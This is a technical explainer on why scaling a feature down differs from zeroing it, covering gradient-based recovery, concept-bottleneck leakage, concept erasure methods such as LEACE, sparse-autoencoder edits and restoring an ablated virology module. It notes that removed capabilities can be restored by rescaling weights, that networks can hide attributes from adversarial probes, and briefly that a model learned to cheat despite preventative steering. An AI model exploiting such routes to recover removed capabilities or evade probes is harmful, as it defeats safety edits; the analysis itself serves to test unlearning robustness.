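Shrinking weights or activations to a hundredth of their size keeps their pattern, so another part of the network may be able to enlarge them again, whereas setting them to zero leaves nothing to enlarge. How much this difference matters in practice depends on what happens to the small signal as it passes through the network, and on whether the later layers are trained to use it.

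### Undoing a small multiplier

Suppose a network scales a feature x by a multiplier m and then by a weight v, so the feature contributes vmx to the output. With v = 1 and m = 0.01, the contribution is a hundredth of x, and raising v to 100 restores it to x. With m = 0, the contribution is 0 for every value of v.

Multiplying a feature by 0.01 is invertible, so the scaled feature carries as much information about the input as the original. Multiplying by 0 removes that information because every value becomes 0.

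Rounding activations to 0 or 1 falls between scaling them down and masking them. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, point out that a real-valued layer in a deterministic network carries, in theory, infinite information about a continuous input. A layer of d binary neurons has only 2^d possible patterns, so it carries at most d bits. In one network they trained on handwritten digits, a binary layer ended up carrying little more than 3.3 bits, about enough to identify the digit.

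A network may still take a long time to learn the restoring weight v. Suppose x and the target both equal 1, the loss is (vm − 1)²/2, and v starts at 0. The gradient for v is proportional to m, and so is the effect of a change in v on the output, so each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − ηm². At a learning rate η of 0.1, the output gets within 1% of the target in 44 steps when m is 1, but takes about 460,000 steps when m is 0.01.

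Adam cancels the factor in the gradient, but v still has to reach 100. That would take about 175,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00057, the peak rate that Roland and colleagues used for their 800-million-parameter model. Their training run was less than a seventh of that length. Recovery is much faster if several weights grow together. Two successive weights that start at 1 only have to reach 10 each, which takes about 16,000 steps. If 100 neurons read the feature in parallel and their outputs add up, each weight only has to reach 1, which takes about 1,750 steps.

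A network can sometimes recover a scaled-down feature without any learning, because transformers contain normalization layers that divide each activation vector by its overall size. If a developer multiplies a whole vector by 0.01, the next normalization layer almost completely undoes the change. But if the developer shrinks only one feature among thousands, the vector's overall size hardly changes, so the feature stays small.

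### Noise, weight decay and frozen layers

Noise added after the multiplier is applied limits recovery, because a later weight that enlarges the signal also enlarges the noise. Dropout adds such noise, and unrelated features that share the same neurons have a similar effect. Suppose x is either 1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The table shows how often the best possible decoder identifies the sign of x.

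| Multiplier | From one copy | From 100 copies with independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 54% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Noise that was already in the feature does no extra harm, since the multiplier shrinks it too.

Weight decay limits how large the restoring weight can grow. With an L2 penalty of λv²/2, training restores a fraction

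$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + \lambda}$$

of the feature. For λ = 0.0001, that is 99% when m is 0.1 but only half when m is 0.01. AdamW's decay works differently. Under a steady gradient, v stops growing near 1/λ, which is 10 for the decay strength of 0.1 that Roland and colleagues used. A single weight could therefore bring a feature scaled by 0.01 back to a tenth of its original size, but two successive weights near 10, or many in parallel, could restore nearly all of it.

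If the later layers are frozen, they can't learn to amplify the scaled-down feature. It contributes a fraction m of what it did before, but even a small contribution can still decide an answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers with equal scores, except that the feature adds 5 to the right one. The model gives that answer a probability of 99.3%. After the feature is scaled by 0.01, the advantage is 0.05 and the probability is 51.2%. The loss rises from 0.007 to 0.668, close to the 0.693 of pure guessing, so the feature looks removed even though a user who always takes the higher-scoring answer is still right every time.

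The user could also lower the sampling temperature, which divides all scores before the model converts them to probabilities. A temperature of 0.01 multiplies the difference by 100 and restores the original 99.3%. In a real model, other features also affect the scores and would often outweigh an advantage of 0.05.

### When rounding turns small into zero

Computers store most activations as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Roland and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Its rounding error is at most about 0.4% of a number's size, whether the number is 3 or 0.03. Scaling by 0.01 mostly changes the exponent, so the feature keeps its relative precision.

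The precision disappears when the network adds the small number to a large one, as transformers do whenever they add a layer's output to the running total of earlier layers. Near 100, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so 100 + 0.03 rounds back to 100. In the 32-bit format they are less than 0.00001 apart, so adding 0.03 still changes the total.

A quantizer's allowed values are equally spaced, so it can round small numbers to 0 even when nothing is added to them. With 8 bits covering the range from −10 to 10, the allowed values are about 0.079 apart, and anything below 0.039 in magnitude becomes 0. The table shows what a later layer gets when it divides a scaled-down feature, originally of size 3, by the multiplier.

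| Multiplier | Stored alone in bfloat16 | Added to 100 in bfloat16, then 100 subtracted | 8-bit quantizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 5.00 | 3.15 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a scaled-down value rounds to zero, it blocks the path as completely as a hard mask. But a developer shouldn't rely on this, because anyone with the model file can run the model at higher precision, where the value is no longer rounded to zero.

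### Real-valued and binary concept scores

Concept bottleneck models provide the most direct tests of how much information a network can extract from small differences. In these models, one network scores an image on human-named concepts, such as "black wings", and a second network predicts the label from those scores alone. A soft model passes on probabilities, while a hard model passes on only 0s and 1s. "Hard" here describes the value passed on, not a multiplier applied to it, so each hard concept still carries one bit.

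In this research, leakage means information about the label that the concepts themselves don't contain. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

where y is the label, c the hard concepts and ĉ the soft ones. H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, so the formula measures how much the soft scores reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the hard ones.

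Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no fours or fives, so the correct scores were always 0. They then froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The scores had retained information about the main way the images varied, and that variation alone could predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. Since training pushed every score towards 0, the second network presumably relied on differences between very small numbers.

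The concepts don't need to be meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images, treated the side each image fell on as a concept, and again predicted whether the digit was odd or even. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Hard (%) | Soft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
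| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A similar network given the pixels reached 99%. Soft concepts approached 99% as their number grew, while hard ones levelled off at about 78%, still well above chance. A theorem in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) helps explain the soft concepts' results. If a linear boundary can separate the classes in the original representation, they will very probably stay separable when the representation is replaced by random real-valued scores, provided the number of scores is proportional to the representation's dimension.

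Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows that information can be harder to use even when it is intact. On an artificial task, the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, and unbounded concept scores gave 95.9%. Passing the scores through a sigmoid, which squeezes them between 0 and 1, lowered accuracy to 89.5%. A sigmoid is invertible, so in principle it loses no information, but it distorted the boundary that the second network had to learn.

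### Training a network to hide information

In the digit experiment, the first network had no reason to encode whether a digit was odd or even. When both parts train together, the label's gradient can train the first network to encode extra information in the soft scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this effect on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. In joint training, a weight λ sets how much predicting the concepts counts relative to predicting the species.

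| Model | All 112 concepts right (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, second part trained on true concepts | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, second part trained on the first part's scores | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Soft, trained together, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, trained together, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, each concept also predicted from earlier ones | 81.4 | 81.7 |

With λ at 0.01, the model almost never got every concept right but still named the species correctly 82.1% of the time. Training only the second part to read the soft scores added about one percentage point. Training both parts together added about ten, so most of the gain probably came from the first part learning what to pass to the second. The comparison between soft and hard models is harder to interpret because the hard models had a more powerful second part.

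Havasi and colleagues then replaced the predicted concepts with the correct ones. Accuracy rose for the hard models but quickly fell for the soft models whose second part had trained on the first part's scores, because the correction erased the hidden information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports the same contrast with newer models. It also retrains models on shuffled concept labels, which should reduce accuracy to chance. A hard model's accuracy fell to about chance, whereas LF-CBM, which uses real-valued scores, stayed almost as accurate as with the true labels.

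The gap between hard and soft models is largest where the concepts are poor predictors of the label. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts and 158 classes. A predictor given the true binary concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard models scored 9–10%, while the soft ones scored 71–75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary classifier. Most of the soft models' accuracy therefore came from something other than the concepts. On the bird photographs, where the concepts are more informative, hard and soft models scored about the same.

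Forty binary values could encode the class, since eight bits are enough to tell 158 classes apart. The hard models avoided this because training tied each value to its concept label. A binary channel trained only on the final label could learn such a code, so restricting values to 0 and 1 doesn't prevent leakage by itself.

Rounding also has to happen before any averaging. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on artificial data where accuracy should be near 50% without leakage, and thresholding the concept scores brought it down to that level. Some of its models averaged predictions over several runs of the concept network with dropout. For these models, the leakage disappeared only when each run's scores were thresholded before the predictions were averaged.

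### Removing a direction from activations

Concept erasure is meant to remove one attribute, such as an author's gender, from a network's activations while keeping everything else. One approach trains the network against an adversary, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute. The network usually receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, so it learns to make the adversary fail.

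Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that a network can still encode an attribute even when the adversary trained to predict it fails. The adversary's accuracy on held-out text fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same activations did substantially better. The pattern held for several tasks, attributes and datasets. A likely reason is that training only requires the network to make its current adversary fail, which it can do by making the attribute's signal small or hard to decode.

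A projection removes a direction outright. Suppose the activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations, and let u be a vector of length 1 that points from the average of one group to the average of the other. The edit is

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x - (1-m)\,(u \cdot x)\,u$$

Setting m = 0 makes the two groups' averages equal. If m is 0.01 instead, a hundredth of the difference between their averages remains, and multiplying a classifier's weight along u by 100 restores its original performance exactly.

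*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) extends the projection to activations with any distribution. The method rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, removes the part that correlates with the attribute, and reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits that remove this correlation (with a constant shift allowed), it changes the activations least on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it removes at most one direction for an attribute with two values. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of steering generative models, deleting a concept's direction from the activations, is equivalent to LEACE when the data already has equal variance in every direction.

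Ravfogel and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the projection through a game against a linear classifier. A projection matrix multiplies some directions by 0 and the others by 1, so it is a hard mask on directions. Because this restriction makes the search difficult, they allow any multiplier between 0 and 1 as long as the multipliers have a fixed sum. They then repeatedly improve the classifier, change the matrix to hinder it, and return the matrix to the allowed set. Exact removal requires at least one multiplier in the final matrix to be exactly 0. If all of them are above 0, the matrix is invertible, and a later layer could restore everything it scaled down.

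### Why exact linear removal leaves traces

Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if some groups differ in average activation. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy. But groups with the same average can still differ in other ways.

Suppose one group's activation x along some direction is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the other's is −3 or 3. Both average 0, so a linear predictor learns nothing. But if one neuron computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, −x), their outputs add up to the absolute value of x, which separates the groups perfectly. Most layers of a language model can compute this, so a later layer can turn the difference in spread back into a difference in averages.

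Even a linear score can reveal a group that a trained linear classifier misses. Suppose group A's activation is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest, so that it averages 0, and group B's is always 0. Training with cross-entropy gives the activation a weight of 0, because with a positive weight the rare −9s would add more loss than the 1s would remove. Yet the rule "above 0.5 means A" is right 95% of the time if the groups are equally large. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because accuracy at a threshold isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one group above the other.

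Mahinpei and colleagues studied concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between concept scores. Although the scores were uncorrelated, a classifier could still predict each concept from the parts of the representation meant for the others.

Belrose and colleagues therefore apply the projection at every layer of a deep network in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. This removes linear traces that one layer has rebuilt before the next layer can use them, though nonlinear traces may remain throughout.

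### Shrinking a direction only during fine-tuning

Developers can also remove a direction while fine-tuning a language model and restore it before use, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on an unwanted concept. In this case, multiplying the direction by a small number can do more harm than leaving it unscaled.

Suppose an intended feature and an unwanted one both equal 1 on every fine-tuning example, and either can predict the target of 1 by itself. The output is v₁ + m·v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the weights on the intended and unwanted features, and m is a multiplier on the unwanted one. Both weights start at 0. After training, the developer sets m back to 1, so the unwanted feature contributes v₂ to the output.

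| Multiplier during fine-tuning | v₂ with plain gradient descent | v₂ with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under Adam, v₁ and v₂ move at the same speed for any positive multiplier. While the feature is scaled down, v₂ has little effect on the output, so nothing stops it from growing along with v₁. When the feature returns to full size, it contributes almost twice as much as it would have without any scaling. A multiplier of exactly 0 avoids this problem because v₂ gets no gradient.

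These figures assume that no other data trains v₂ and that the gradients for v₂ stay well above Adam's ε. If the developer left the multiplier in place after training, the unwanted feature would contribute only m·v₂, or 0.091 for a multiplier of 0.1. In the GRAFT experiments, preventative steering, which also changes activations only during training, didn't stop the model from learning to cheat.

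### Scaling, zeroing and clamping features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many directions, called features, with only a few active on any given text. Developers can edit features individually by multiplying them by a small number, setting them to zero, or clamping them to a fixed value.

| Edit | Feature that was 2 | Feature that was 8 | Can a later layer tell them apart? |
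|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Set to 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Clamp to −4 | −4 | −4 | No |

Clamping the feature on every input blocks its information as completely as zeroing does, because a constant does not vary with the text. Clamping to −4 also pushes the output away from the concept, which may suppress the concept more strongly but disrupts the output on unrelated text. To limit that damage, a developer might clamp the feature only when it is active. It would then be 0 when inactive and −4 when active, and this difference could still signal to later layers whether the concept was present.

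Neither edit changes information about the concept that lies outside the edited feature. Two features with overlapping directions can carry some of the same information, and the autoencoder's reconstruction never matches the original activations exactly. A developer who adds the difference back to keep the model accurate may also add back part of the concept. Alshami and colleagues' benchmark includes a score that falls as a feature's direction gets closer to those of other features. They describe it as a test for geometric redundancy, not meaning, so a high score doesn't show that a concept has only one feature.

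### Turning a GRAM module back up

Roland and colleagues scaled one GRAM module in a trained 800-million-parameter language model by turning up its dial t, with the other modules at 0. The table gives the compute ratios they measured, along with the results for a low-rank adapter scaled in the same way.

| | t = 0 | t between 0 and 1 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, GRAM module | Near its ablated value | Rises steadily | About 0.98 |
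| Virology, low-rank adapter on a filtered model | Near its ablated value | Rises steadily | About 0.95 |
| General text, both methods | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |

The modules for the other three subjects behaved the same way. The later layers had trained only with each module fully on or off, and they stayed frozen when the modules were set to values in between. The rising curve therefore shows how much a frozen network can use, and a retrained network could recover more.

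If a developer released a model with a module set to t = 0.01, virology performance would probably look close to the ablated level, but anyone with the model file could multiply the module's output by 100 and bring performance back to about 0.98. Setting t to 0 while leaving the module's weights in the file would be no safer, because they could change t back to 1. Setting t to 0 prevents people from restoring the capability this way only if the developer also deletes the weights or controls the switch, for example by running the model on its own servers.

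### Copies of the same feature

These comparisons concern a single path, but networks often store the same information in several places. If a capability depends equally on two copies of a feature, shrinking both copies can weaken the capability more than zeroing one.

| Edit | Capability left without retraining | What later weights need to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero one copy | 50% | Doubling |
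| Shrink both copies to a tenth | 10% | Growing tenfold |
| Zero both copies | 0% | Nothing on these paths would help |

Redundancy also makes ablating a direction during fine-tuning less effective. Suppose the unwanted feature has an exact copy that the developer doesn't know about. Without ablation, the intended feature and the two unwanted ones would each supply a third of the output. If the developer zeroes one unwanted feature, the intended feature and the copy would each supply half, so the unwanted share would fall only from 67% to 50%.

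Copies of a feature can form after the developer makes the edit, as in the experiment where other neurons took over the deleted concept of place names. A hard zero prevents recovery through the path it blocks, but the rest of the network can relearn the feature from the input if labelled examples are available.
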